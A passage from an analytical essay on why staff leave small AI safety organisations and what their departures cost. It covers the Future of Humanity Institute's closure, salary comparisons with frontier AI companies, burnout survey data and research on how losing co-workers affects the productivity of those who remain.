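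In 2021 FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned that August. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations roles and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. The faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. By the time she left, FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

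Sandberg says the freeze caused the institute to lose lead researchers and especially its junior cohort. The juniors, he adds, have since done very well elsewhere. The governance team also carried on under another name, so far more of these people stayed in the field than at the institute.

Some of FHI's management problems came from within the institute. In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his research ahead of relations with the university and was reluctant to spend time communicating with staff. Singh told Ough that she had knocked on Bostrom's door only seven or eight times in five years. Being left alone helped Bostrom concentrate, and he wanted his researchers to have the same freedom from interruption, but this approach suited people who needed little guidance. The letter eventually reached the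 faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it had set the institute back administratively by about a year.

The university had complaints too. Staff used Gmail instead of the official email system and travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to keep paying for a guest's SIM card nobody had cancelled. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg concedes that FHI neglected university politics and failed to gracefully replace its informal early structure as it grew. The Global Priorities Institute, a research group in the same faculty with a more conventional academic style, outlasted FHI, which suggests the faculty's rules alone didn't make survival impossible.

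FHI also lost its director for part of 2023. In January, Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence. The university suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues. Staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but the university wouldn't discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it didn't consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

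Senior staff looked for ways to save the Future of Humanity Institute. They considered hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty and leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff valued their connection with Oxford. According to the institute's closing statement, the philosophy faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, had learned of the closure in March from a university IT worker who needed his computer back.

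The faculty's reasons for the freeze are much less clear than its effects. Bostrom says the university's stated reason was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and that it told him the email had played no part. Oxford hasn't contradicted this, but it gave Ough only a short general statement, and the faculty's chair declined to comment. Sandberg, who worked at FHI, warns that his account isn't unbiased. Ough's article appeared in *Asterisk*, which has funding from FHI's largest donor.

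FHI is weak evidence that small organisations lose people because of their own limits, since it had money and room to grow until the faculty imposed the hiring freeze. Without the freeze, it could at least have tried to replace Cotton-Barratt and Singh. Better delegation might have kept some people longer, but it couldn't have filled the posts of those who left. Bostrom later wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

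## Pay, short grants and burnout

Most small AI safety organisations can hire whoever they like, but only for as long as the current grant lasts and at salaries it will cover. The Future of Humanity Institute, by contrast, had millions of pounds that it couldn't spend on staff.

### What experienced candidates ask for

*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, a 2026 essay, lists three things that experienced people want before they leave a good job for a mission-driven one: at least two years of secured funding, a role that will look impressive on a CV, and pay that bears some relation to what they could earn elsewhere. The essay grew out of interviews with senior people in AI assurance (checking that AI systems are safe), who repeatedly complained that organisations in the field didn't offer these things.

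The essay accepts that a six-month project can suit someone at the start of a career, who has few commitments and wants to try different kinds of work. Later, people have more commitments and recruiters judge their career steps more harshly. If that is right, staff can outgrow an employer that suited them at 24, even if the job doesn't change.

The essay puts the largest reasonable pay cut at around 50% for someone with similar responsibilities. The figure is based on market data from Carta, a company that sells compensation software. In research and operations, moving from the 90th percentile of pay to the 25th lowers a salary by around 40%. Moving from an employer with more than 500 staff to a medium-sized one lowers it by roughly another 10%, as does moving from a medium-sized employer to one with fewer than 25. Together these steps leave about 49% of the original salary (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9).

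This calculation measures how much salaries differ between a generous large company and a modest small one. It doesn't measure how large a cut people will accept, so the 50% is only a rule of thumb. Someone who moved to a median salary instead of one at the 25th percentile would take a pay cut of about 39%.

The 50% also leaves out bonuses and equity, which for the strongest performers can exceed base salary. Nonprofits rarely offer either, so the most capable people give up the most. The essay's example is a project that needs someone with a neurosurgeon's skill and work ethic and offers $200,000 a year. That might be by far the organisation's highest salary, but a neurosurgeon earning $1 million would take an 80% cut.

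The essay argues that funders can't treat these three needs as unreasonable in the people they fund when they meet all three for their own staff. It cites the vaccine funder CEPI, whose chief executive earns more than $800,000. The argument works well for pay but less well for security. A foundation can promise its staff long-term security only by holding on to its money, and if it made the same promise to every grantee, it couldn't stop funding projects that fail. The essay suggests reviews after six and twelve months to catch failing projects. But if the funder can end a two-year grant after six months, staff have less security than its length suggests.

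### Promises on a one-year grant

Suppose the director of the twelve-person evaluator wants to keep Hanna by promising to make her head of testing in 18 months. If the new job is to last at least two years, the director needs funding until month 42. With one-year grants, that takes three renewals, in months 12, 24 and 36. If each has a 90% chance of success, the director has a 73% chance of being able to keep the promise (0.9³). With two-year grants, a single renewal in month 24 is enough, and the chance rises to 90%. The gain would be smaller if funders were stricter about renewing larger grants.

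Renewals can also come too late to keep staff. If Hanna needs four months to find a job and can't afford a gap in her income, she has to start looking in month 8 of a one-year grant. The funder might not decide until month 11. By then she may have an offer with a deadline, and she may accept it a few weeks before the evaluator gets its money. An organisation can therefore lose staff because their jobs are insecure, even if it never runs out of money. It will tend to lose those with the best job prospects first, and each departure weakens the application the funder is considering.

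Fixed-term contracts create the same problem. Research fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) get two-year contracts that may be renewable, according to GovAI's *Research Fellow*. This meets the essay's minimum on the first day, but a year later the fellow has only one year left and good reason to look for another job. Well-funded employers can have this problem too, since the Future of Humanity Institute relied on short contracts even when it had plenty of money.

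Nobody seems to have published data on whether resignations cluster before grants run out. To find out, several small organisations would need to pool the dates of their resignations and how many months of funding they had left at each one.

### What the jobs pay

Some nonprofits now advertise base salaries close to those at frontier AI companies. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) offered $350,000 to $500,000 in San Francisco, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* offers $295,000 to $500,000. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a Berkeley job running tests on new models, offers $286,000 to $503,000.

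Other nonprofits pay much less for technical research. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, advertised $140,000 to $200,000 for a research engineer or scientist. In a notice that probably dates from 2025, FAR.AI advertised $120,000 to $190,000 for a research scientist, depending on experience and location.

| Employer | Job | Base salary | Midpoint | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 | Yes |
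| OpenAI | Alignment researcher | $295,000–$500,000 | $397,500 | Yes |
| METR | Evaluation engineer | $286,000–$503,000 | $394,500 | No |
| Center for AI Safety | Research engineer or scientist | $140,000–$200,000 | $170,000 | No |
| FAR.AI | Research scientist | $120,000–$190,000 | $155,000 | No |

The midpoint of METR's advertised salary range is 7% below Anthropic's, while the Center for AI Safety's is 60% below. By the essay's rule of thumb, the sacrifice is trivial at METR and too large at the Center for AI Safety. These comparisons are rough because the ranges may cover different levels of seniority and advertisements don't show what people earn. Most of the nonprofits here are well known, and a five-person group may pay less than any of them.

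The companies' pay has also risen quickly. An earlier advertisement for the same San Francisco job, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, listed a salary of $315,000 to $340,000, and the top of the range has since risen 47%. A nonprofit that had budgeted against the older figures and had a year left on its grant would have struggled to respond.

METR's salaries have kept up with the companies'. An early METR advertisement, probably from late 2023, offered $158,000 to $276,000, and the current range starts above $276,000. A nonprofit can evidently match the companies' base salaries if its donors are willing to pay for it.

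The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists five pay levels at Resolution, the new alignment research organisation, from $236,000 to $930,000 for people who work in person. A senior engineer gets $451,000 and a "staff" engineer, one level up, gets $670,000, so engineers can get a large rise without waiting for a management post to open. Remote staff, whom Resolution hires only in exceptional cases, get 40% less at the first four levels. That could matter to experienced people whose partners or children can't move to Berkeley or London.

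In London, Anthropic pays much more than the public sector. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered £250,000 to £270,000. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists research jobs at the UK's AI Security Institute at £65,000 to £145,000, with an employer pension contribution of 28.97%. Even if that contribution applied to the whole £145,000, the total would be about £187,000, a quarter less than the bottom of Anthropic's range. The institute now has to compete with well-funded nonprofits too. According to Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*, some of Resolution's founders came from the institute's alignment team.

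Pay is lower outside technical research. GovAI's *Research Fellow* lists typical London pay as £80,000 to £100,000, though a governance researcher may not be able to earn an engineer's salary. In May 2026, FAR.AI offered $170,000 to $270,000 for a research lead and $110,000 to $140,000 for a technical recruiter. The top of the recruiter's range is below the bottom of the research lead's, which gives generalists one more reason to want promotion.

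### Shares in Anthropic

Base salary leaves out equity, a stake in the company that a nonprofit can't offer. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, estimated the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each.

A typical employee has much less than that average. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million. If so, the median is probably around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. A few hundred early employees with $100 million or more account for much of the difference.

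People who join now can't expect similar gains. Employees' stock options let them buy shares at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91, according to Cameron. At $83, each share was worth more than 28 times that. A new recruit whose equity reflects today's price would need the company to become implausibly large to do as well. The main change for Hanna is that she could eventually sell equity from Anthropic, so she can treat it more like salary when she compares offers.

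Anthropic's IPO probably won't have a visible effect on people who already work there until 2027. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

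After that, some may leave for work that pays far less. Someone with several million dollars in the bank can take a job at the Center for AI Safety without worrying about the salary, and can tolerate a one-year grant. Small organisations might gain experienced managers they could not otherwise afford. Others will stay until more of their shares vest (become theirs to keep), though Jacob Coxon resigned before his shares vested.

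Generous employees also have a reason to stay, because Anthropic matches their gifts of equity to charity. If the match were one to one, a gift of $1 million would provide $2 million, enough to run a group of ten for a year. An engineer could reasonably conclude that she would do more for AI safety by keeping her job and funding ten other people.

The listing could also make small organisations more secure. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Pollard also quotes Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, who thought in July that the funder might "grow a lot". But donors may prefer global health or animal welfare, and Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy warned that spending charitable money well is difficult. Much of the new money would also depend on one company's share price. Directors who hope to receive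 some of it still can't offer staff three-year contracts.

### How a shared mission affects pay

People often accept lower pay for work they believe in. In 2005, the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak published a model of "motivated agents", workers who care about both their pay and whether their project succeeds.

In a simplified version, the project succeeds with probability e, which is also the worker's level of effort. Effort costs her e²/2. She gets a fixed salary w, a bonus b if the project succeeds, and satisfaction worth θ to her if it succeeds. Overall, the job is worth:

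w + e(b + θ) − e²/2

Her best choice of effort is b + θ, so the job is then worth w + (b + θ)²/2 to her. If her best alternative is worth u, she will accept any salary of at least:

u − (b + θ)²/2

Suppose Hanna would get no bonus and a bank job would be worth $400,000 a year to her, after allowing for the effort involved. If success at the evaluator is worth $600,000 to her, the mission makes up for $180,000 of salary (0.6²/2 = 0.18, in millions of dollars), so she will work there for $220,000. If the bank then offers another $100,000, she will need $320,000 to stay. The mission lowers the salary she will accept, but that salary still rises with the market.

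If Hanna came to value the project's success half as much, she would put in half the effort, the mission would make up for only $45,000 in salary, and she would need to be paid $355,000. A salary that was high enough for three years can become too low because the director changed the project or Hanna changed her mind about it, and her exit interview might record the reason as pay.

A frontier company's safety team also offers a mission. If it offered her the equivalent of the same $400,000, and success there were worth $500,000 to her, the job would be worth $525,000. The evaluator would have to pay her at least $345,000, compared with $220,000 when the bank was her only alternative. Small organisations therefore can't rely on idealism to keep people when a richer employer offers similar work. Fore reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than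 the money, so it is competing with small organisations for the same kind of person.

Besley and Ghatak emphasise the match between a worker's idea of the mission and the employer's. A good match lets the employer get more effort with weaker financial incentives. This favours small organisations with a distinctive purpose. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR because he wanted to check AI companies from outside, which he could not have done at Anthropic at any salary.

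The model doesn't measure how much people in AI safety value the mission. It also assumes that workers correctly judge how much effort is good for them, and people who think the world is at stake may misjudge this.

### The burnout survey

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking, discussed a survey of people in high-impact work on an 80,000 Hours podcast. The survey covered existential risk, AI, animal welfare and effective altruism community building. The episode's summary (Rodriguez, 2026, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*) gives the sample as about 80 people, though between about 60 and 110 answered each question.

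Of the respondents, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 60% had imposter syndrome (a feeling of not being good enough to be there), 59% had some experience of burnout, 56% felt guilt and 54% felt anxious. The median respondent reported six problems. About half (52%) thought these problems reduced their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or depression.

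The percentages are probably too high for the workforce as a whole, because people who struggle have more reason to answer a survey about psychological difficulties. People who had already burned out and left were unlikely to take part, which biases the results in the other direction. Even with a random sample of 80, the 45% could be off by about 11 percentage points. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in the field for less than ten years. The published results don't separate small employers from large ones, or AI safety from animal welfare.

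Considering leaving is also very different from leaving. If one in ten of the 45% who had considered it left each year, the annual loss would be 4.5%. If all of them left within a year, the field would lose almost half its people, which is hard to reconcile with the share of fellowship alumni who still work in it. The 45% also includes people who only thought about cutting back, and someone who cuts her week from 60 hours to 45 may stay longer as a result.

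The respondents linked overwork to departures, and many advised newcomers to work at a sustainable pace. As Greenberg summarised it, people who focus on sacrifice go through cycles of boom and bust, or burn out and have to leave or change their work. This advice comes from people who have stayed, so it is a reason to investigate the link but does not measure it.

### Why the work wears people out

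The causes of the strain affect how much of it small organisations could fix. Short grants and inexperienced managers are probably more common at small employers, but the possibility of human extinction is just as troubling to staff at a large one such as Google DeepMind.

Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's host, had spoken to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. From those conversations, she described a chronic, low-grade state of emergency in which people compulsively check the news and feel unable to slow down. A senior programme manager who has worked closely with people across AI safety thought burnout could be high even among those who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to justify stopping. The high rate of guilt in the survey fits this explanation.

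But some of the pressure is more ordinary. Rodriguez had thought she worked hard purely to have an impact, then noticed she also wanted people to admire her for it. Greenberg thought people in a community that values hard work can end up competing over who works hardest. He also described visits to the San Francisco Bay Area where he couldn't have a conversation that wasn't about AI, even at social events. People who live and spend their evenings with colleagues would have trouble switching off in many lines of work.

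In an online discussion of the survey, one commenter argued that the results looked much like those for early-career academics. In a survey of 7,600 postdocs, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. In a study of 302 Australian doctoral students, 42% had frequent imposter thoughts. In a survey of 6,320 doctoral students, 78% put work-life balance among their five main concerns. The commenter found these figures with a chatbot, and the questions don't match those in the original survey well. Worrying about work-life balance, for example, isn't the same as being unable to switch off. Still, the comparison makes it harder to assume that the rates in the original survey are unusual or must come from thinking about catastrophe.

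Someone else drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They argued that academia has low pay, too many people with doctorates and little job security, whereas AI safety is well funded. If AI safety has similar rates of distress without those problems, something else must be causing the distress, and the risk of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

The first commenter replied that much of the AI safety workforce isn't secure. Many people move between placements of nine to twelve weeks, or three to five months, and have to apply again each time, while postdocs usually have multi-year contracts. This is a good point about fellows and independent researchers, but it applies less to the permanent staff of an organisation with two years of funding. Nobody knows how many people are in each position, because no public census of the field separates them.

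Burnout rates can be similar among postdocs and AI safety staff even if the causes differ. For example, job insecurity could account for nearly all of the burnout among postdocs but only half of it in AI safety, with the moral stakes of the work accounting for the rest. Another commenter pointed out that these stakes are also why many people join and work hard, so an employer can't simply remove that source of stress.

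Weak management is a third possible cause. The evidence for it in AI safety is thin, mainly a few residents' complaints about senior colleagues, but it could make the other problems worse. A manager who sets clear priorities and tells people when they have done enough might help someone who feels guilty about going home, but an organisation with one overworked director probably has nobody doing this.

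### How to tell the causes apart

The cheapest way to test whether job insecurity is the main cause of strain would be to survey the same staff every few months as a grant runs down. If it is, strain should rise as the grant's end approaches and fall soon after a renewal. If strain stays the same, the more likely causes are the stakes of the work, the workload or the management.

The Anthropic listing offers another test. By mid-2027, many safety researchers there may have enough money not to worry about their next job. If they report as much burnout as before, money worries can't have been the main cause. The test is imperfect because these researchers may also have doubts about their employer that an evaluator's staff don't share.

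Researchers could isolate the effect of the moral stakes by comparing people who do the same job under the same manager but disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. They could also compare AI safety staff with people of the same age at start-ups with similar size, pay and funding. They could isolate the effect of management by comparing teams within one organisation, where everyone depends on the same grant, or by following the same people when they get a new manager.

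Such studies would need far more people than Greenberg's survey reached. If 60% of staff with less than a year of funding were burned out, compared with 45% of everyone else, a study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Together, the two groups would equal nearly a third of the 1,100 people on the 2025 list of AI safety organisations. The nonprofit Rethink Wellbeing opened a broader survey to any adult who engages with effective altruism, the *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* (2026), and promised results within the year. It may reach more people, but they will also have chosen to take part.

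Finding out whether burnout causes departures would take longer. Researchers would have to record how burned out staff are now and check who has left a year or two later. They would also need to ask those who left why, preferably through someone outside the organisation, since few people will tell a former director that their management caused the burnout.

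## What is lost when a team breaks up

Whatever the reason for a resignation, work stops while the post is empty, someone has to find and train a replacement, unwritten knowledge disappears, and the remaining staff lose a colleague they had learned to work with. A director can estimate the cost of the vacancy and training fairly easily. The loss of knowledge and working relationships is harder to see, and for a research team it may be larger.

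### Eight person-months

Suppose that Hanna's post at the twelve-person evaluator stays empty for four months after she resigns. Her successor then works at half of Hanna's output for six months, so the evaluator loses another three months of work. Colleagues spend a total of one month reading applications, interviewing candidates and teaching the new engineer. The evaluator has lost eight person-months (4 + 3 + 1), or about 6% of what twelve people can do in a year. At an annual attrition rate of 25%, it would lose 24 person-months to three such departures, equal to a year's work by two people.

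The total depends heavily on how the employer fills the post. These figures, in person-months, are all illustrative:

| Situation | Empty post | Successor's learning | Colleagues' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| A fellow who already knows the work starts at once | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Long search for a head of operations | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The last row isn't a worst case, given how much staff time some small teams have spent on such searches.

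The evaluator also saves four months' salary during the vacancy, which offsets part of the eight months of lost work. If a month's work is worth what the evaluator pays for it, the net cost is four months' salary (8 − 4). If it is worth twice as much, the net cost is twelve months' salary (8 × 2 − 4). Boudreau, in an article for finance executives, mentions the idea that each avoided departure saves at least 1.5 times the person's salary, but warns that the true picture may be more complex. In Hanna's case, a saving that large would require each month's work to be worth 2.75 times its salary. The director of a nonprofit trying to prevent a catastrophe may well believe it is worth that much, but this is hard to check when nobody buys the work at a market price.

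### What only Hanna knew

Hanna's successor can be a fully trained engineer and still not know the evaluator's test software as well as she did. If an update breaks the software three months after she leaves, and four colleagues each lose half their time for six weeks, the organisation loses another three person-months. The director would probably not attribute that loss to her resignation.

AI coding agents reduce part of this loss, because they can read Hanna's code and explain what it does. But they can't recover what she never wrote down, such as the approaches she tried and abandoned, and her successor may spend a month retrying one of them.

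A second person could learn the software as a precaution, but this also takes time. One day a week comes to 2.4 person-months a year. If Hanna has a 25% chance of leaving that year and the precaution would save three person-months when she does, the expected saving is 0.75 person-months. By this measure, a day a week is too much, but two hours a week (0.6 person-months a year) is just about worth it. A director who lets one person become the only expert may therefore be using scarce time sensibly, even though it looks careless after that person resigns.

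Hanna can also still answer questions. An hour on the phone with her could save her successor a week, if she left on good terms and her new employer allows it.

### Ten pairs in a team of five

A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of five has ten. If one person leaves, four pairs break and six remain. If the team instead splits into groups of two and three, six pairs break (2 × 3) and four remain. One departure breaks 2/n of the pairs, which is 40% in a team of five and 17% among the evaluator's twelve staff.

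The number of working relationships the field loses also depends on whether people leave together. If three of the five take jobs with three different employers, nine of the ten pairs break. If the three leave as a group, only six break, because the three pairs among them survive, as they did for the researchers who left Epoch to found Mechanize. The old employer's staff retention is the same in both cases, since it has two people and one pair left.

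The number of pairs doesn't measure how much they are worth. Two people who share only an office count the same as two who write every paper together. If most of a five-person team's best work comes from one such partnership, splitting the team into groups of two and three may do little harm if the partners stay together, even though it breaks six pairs. If one partner resigns, only four pairs are broken, but the team's most important project could end. Some pairs also work badly together, and both people may do better apart.

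### Inventors who lost a co-inventor

Ordinary separations are poor evidence of what a working relationship is worth, because colleagues who work badly together are more likely to part. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) avoided this problem by studying 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents. They then used patent and tax records to follow 14,150 people who had shared a patent with an inventor who died and 13,350 who had shared one with a matched inventor.

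The two groups' earnings and patents followed similar paths until the death and then slowly diverged. Eight years later, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, or about $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower.

Survivors applied for about 9% fewer patents over the whole period after the death. When Jaravel and colleagues excluded patents that the pair had filed together, the drop was only about 3%, so most of the loss was joint work that could no longer happen. The survivors' patents with other people also fell slightly, which suggests that they did not easily find someone else to work with.

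Coworkers who had never shared a patent with the inventor who died lost nothing measurable. They became slightly more likely to have a job and applied for slightly more patents, perhaps because the death improved their chances of promotion and left them a larger share of the firm's resources. This makes it unlikely that disruption to the whole firm caused the co-inventors' losses. It also suggests that a resignation mostly harms the two or three people who worked closely with the leaver, and that other colleagues may even gain.

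Seniority also mattered. Survivors tended to lose more when the person who died had earned more than they did, and showed no clear loss when that person had earned less. This fits the shortage of mentors in AI safety, where a junior who loses her supervisor probably loses more than the supervisor would if the junior left.

Jaravel and colleagues also asked whether good partnerships depend mainly on finding the right person or on time spent together, and time seemed to matter more. Survivors with many inventors nearby doing similar work found new co-inventors sooner, but their earnings and patents fell just as much as other survivors' did. The fall should have been smaller for them if finding the right person were the main difficulty. The loss also grew steadily with the years since the pair's first joint patent, and every four additional years added about as much as the average loss. The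 evidence on time together is weaker than the evidence on the main effect, because people who started working together early may differ in other ways from those who started late.

If partnerships improve with time, a small organisation whose researchers usually leave after two years will have few good ones to lose. Each departure will seem to do little harm, but only because earlier departures prevented better partnerships from forming. A director might find an excellent replacement within a month and still wait years for a partnership as productive as the last one.

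These results can't be applied directly to resignations, because death ends a partnership completely, whereas inventors who change jobs often keep working with former teammates. Jaravel and colleagues found that, for teams that applied for a patent in 2002, 30% of the members' other patents between 1997 and 2007 also listed a teammate. Among patents that belonged to a different company or institution, the share was still 22%. AI safety researchers can likewise keep writing papers together after one of them changes jobs. If they do, most of the 9% loss need not occur.

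Whether former teammates can keep working together depends on where the leaver goes. If Hanna moves to another nonprofit, she and her old colleagues can probably finish their paper and start another. If she joins a frontier company, she may have to keep her new work confidential, and her old colleagues may not want to tell her about tests they plan to run on that company's models. Her departure would then be much closer to the inventors' case, although she would still be working in AI safety.

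As a very rough comparison, suppose Hanna belonged to a team of five. If her four teammates each lost 9% of their output, the team would lose 4.3 person-months a year, and within two years the total would exceed the eight person-months spent on replacing her. If they each lost 3%, the team would lose 1.4 person-months a year, and the total would take more than five years to exceed eight. The higher figure involves some double counting, since a missing joint patent counts against every surviving co-inventor. But the average pair in the study had shared only 1.7 patents, and had applied for the last one about six years before the death. A team whose members work together every day may lose more.

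### Analysts and surgeons

People who leave a team can also do worse afterwards. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) examined 1,052 highly ranked stock analysts at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Of those who changed banks, 46% did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not returned to its old level five years later. The teams they joined also functioned worse, and many of the analysts soon left again.

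Groysberg, Lee and Nanda's *Can They Take It With Them?* compares how analysts performed after different kinds of move between banks. Performance declined most among analysts who moved alone or to a bank with weaker capabilities. Those who moved between similar banks performed worse for two years. Analysts who moved to a stronger bank or brought teammates with them had no significant decline in the short or long term.

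This is encouraging for groups that leave together, but it doesn't prove that bringing colleagues protects someone's performance. A bank may hire a whole team only when the team is exceptionally good, and an analyst who can demand jobs for her colleagues can probably also demand better support. Some of the general decline may also come from timing. An analyst is most attractive to rivals after an unusually good year, and the next year is likely to be worse even if she stays.

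For AI safety, perhaps the most useful finding concerns the direction of the move. A researcher who leaves a frontier company for a nonprofit gives up computing power, internal tools and engineers who can fix them. If researchers resemble analysts, her performance will probably drop for a few years, which wouldn't necessarily mean that her new employer hired the wrong person. But a researcher who joins METR to check AI companies from outside is also changing what she works on, so her old job may be a poor standard for judging the new one.

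*The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) compares heart surgeons' results across hospitals without relying on anyone changing jobs, because the surgeons it studied operated at several hospitals within a short period. When a surgeon had recently done more operations at a hospital, his patients there had a lower death rate, after adjusting for how sick they were. Additional operations at other hospitals brought no significant improvement. Differences in talent can't easily explain this, since the comparison is between the same surgeon's results at different hospitals. However, a surgeon might direct more patients to the hospital where he already gets the best results, which would make practice there look more useful than it is.

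*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, a later study of 71 surgeons and more than 6,500 operations, found that experience with a particular procedure improved performance more than experience with related ones, but was also more specific to the hospital. Similarly, Hanna's knowledge of how language models behave would be useful anywhere, while her much deeper knowledge of the evaluator's software would lose most of its value when she left.

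AI safety researchers are probably more like inventors than surgeons. A surgeon needs the nurses and equipment in the room and can't bring them along for an afternoon at another hospital, whereas a researcher can open the same shared document from a new office. Operations staff are more like surgeons than researchers are, because their skill includes knowing one fiscal sponsor's rules, one funder's habits and which colleagues need reminding about receipts.

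### Turnover and performance

Across organisations, the link between turnover and performance is weak, even though departures can do this much damage to individual teams. *Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) combined 159 studies of organisations and their units. In the 121 that compared turnover with performance, the average correlation was −0.04, on a scale where −1 means that performance always falls in step with rising turnover and 0 means no linear relationship. At that level, the two measures share about 0.2% of their variation (the square of the correlation).

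The correlation with turnover varied considerably by outcome. It was −0.23 for innovation (about 5% of the variation) and −0.22 for quality of service, while sales and labour costs had no significant relationship with turnover. Innovation is the outcome closest to research, so the small average correlation probably understates the risk for a research nonprofit. An earlier paper, *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013), found a correlation of −0.08 for managers and −0.12 when performance was measured by quality or safety. These correlations are also small, but they are consistent with the view that the effect of turnover depends on who leaves and what work they do.

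Many of the studies covered shops, restaurants, banks and factories. A new cashier may reach full speed within weeks and not depend on particular colleagues, whereas a new research lead needs much longer. Even in research, a correlation across organisations can't show the effect of one departure. Two evaluation organisations with 25% turnover look identical in such data, even if one lost three struggling employees and the other lost its founders.

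It is also uncertain whether turnover causes poor performance. Poor performance may instead raise turnover, if people leave because an organisation is failing. Hancock and colleagues found no significant relationship between performance and later turnover, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. Good management could also lower turnover and improve performance independently.

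Turnover correlates much more strongly, at 0.35, with other changes in personnel, such as transfers and dismissals. Hancock and colleagues interpret this as a sign that departures are contagious, because staff who see a colleague find a better job realise they could do the same, and may also inherit that colleague's work. If each resignation from the evaluator had a 20% chance of triggering one more, one initial resignation would mean 1.25 departures in total, on average (1 ÷ 0.8), and the expected loss would rise from eight person-months to ten. But a bad manager or an expiring grant can also make several people leave without influencing one another, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

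Experts disagree about whether moderate turnover is good for an organisation. Hancock and colleagues tested for a curved relationship between turnover and performance, using data from 35 studies, and concluded that performance might be best at some middle level of turnover. The evidence for this is slight, because the correlation for the curved part of the relationship was only 0.004. Its positive sign would also normally indicate a curve that bends upwards, such as damage that levels off as turnover rises, not a peak in the middle. In a 2013 meta-analysis, which The Psychologist summarised for the British Psychological Society, Park and Shaw concluded instead that "lower turnover is always better". That is too strong, since they also found no clear relationship between the rate of dismissals and performance.

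### When a break-up helps

Some of the people who leave were doing the job badly. Williams and Livingstone's *Another Look at The Relationship Between Performance and Voluntary Turnover* (1994) combined 55 studies of about 15,000 people and found that poor performers were more likely than others to resign, especially where pay depended on performance. It also found signs that the best performers leave more often than average ones, presumably because they have the best offers. AI safety nonprofits rarely pay bonuses, so they may lose fewer of their poor performers than a company would, while still losing their strongest people to richer employers.

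Poor performance may reflect the job more than the person. Someone who struggles to run tests on a fixed schedule may be excellent at starting new lines of research. If she finds a job that suits her and the evaluator finds someone who likes running tests, both may gain more than the eight person-months it took to replace her. One CFAR employee explained that group's early departures in roughly this way.

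People who leave also take knowledge to places that lack it. Suppose a second evaluator hires Hanna, and what she learned from her earlier mistakes saves it a year of an engineer's time. The first evaluator lost eight person-months when she left, so the field gains four overall. If the first evaluator had published her software, though, the second could have had part of the benefit without hiring her.

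Inventors whose co-inventor died produced slightly fewer patents even in their other work, so they had probably learned something from each other. Colleagues who had never shared a patent with the inventor who died showed no measurable decline, which suggests that such knowledge passes mainly between people who work closely together. A nonprofit that hires Hanna but has her work alone may therefore learn little from her. At the banks that hired star analysts, the existing teams even did worse.

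A different argument for breaking up teams comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), who analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams tended to disrupt their fields with new ideas, while large teams tended to develop existing ones. To measure this, they looked at what later authors cited. If a is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its references, the paper's disruption score is:

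(a − b) / (a + b + c)

A paper with a = 6, b = 2 and c = 12 scores 0.2. A high score means later authors treated the paper as a new starting point and stopped citing what came before it. A negative score means they mostly cited it together with the work it built on.

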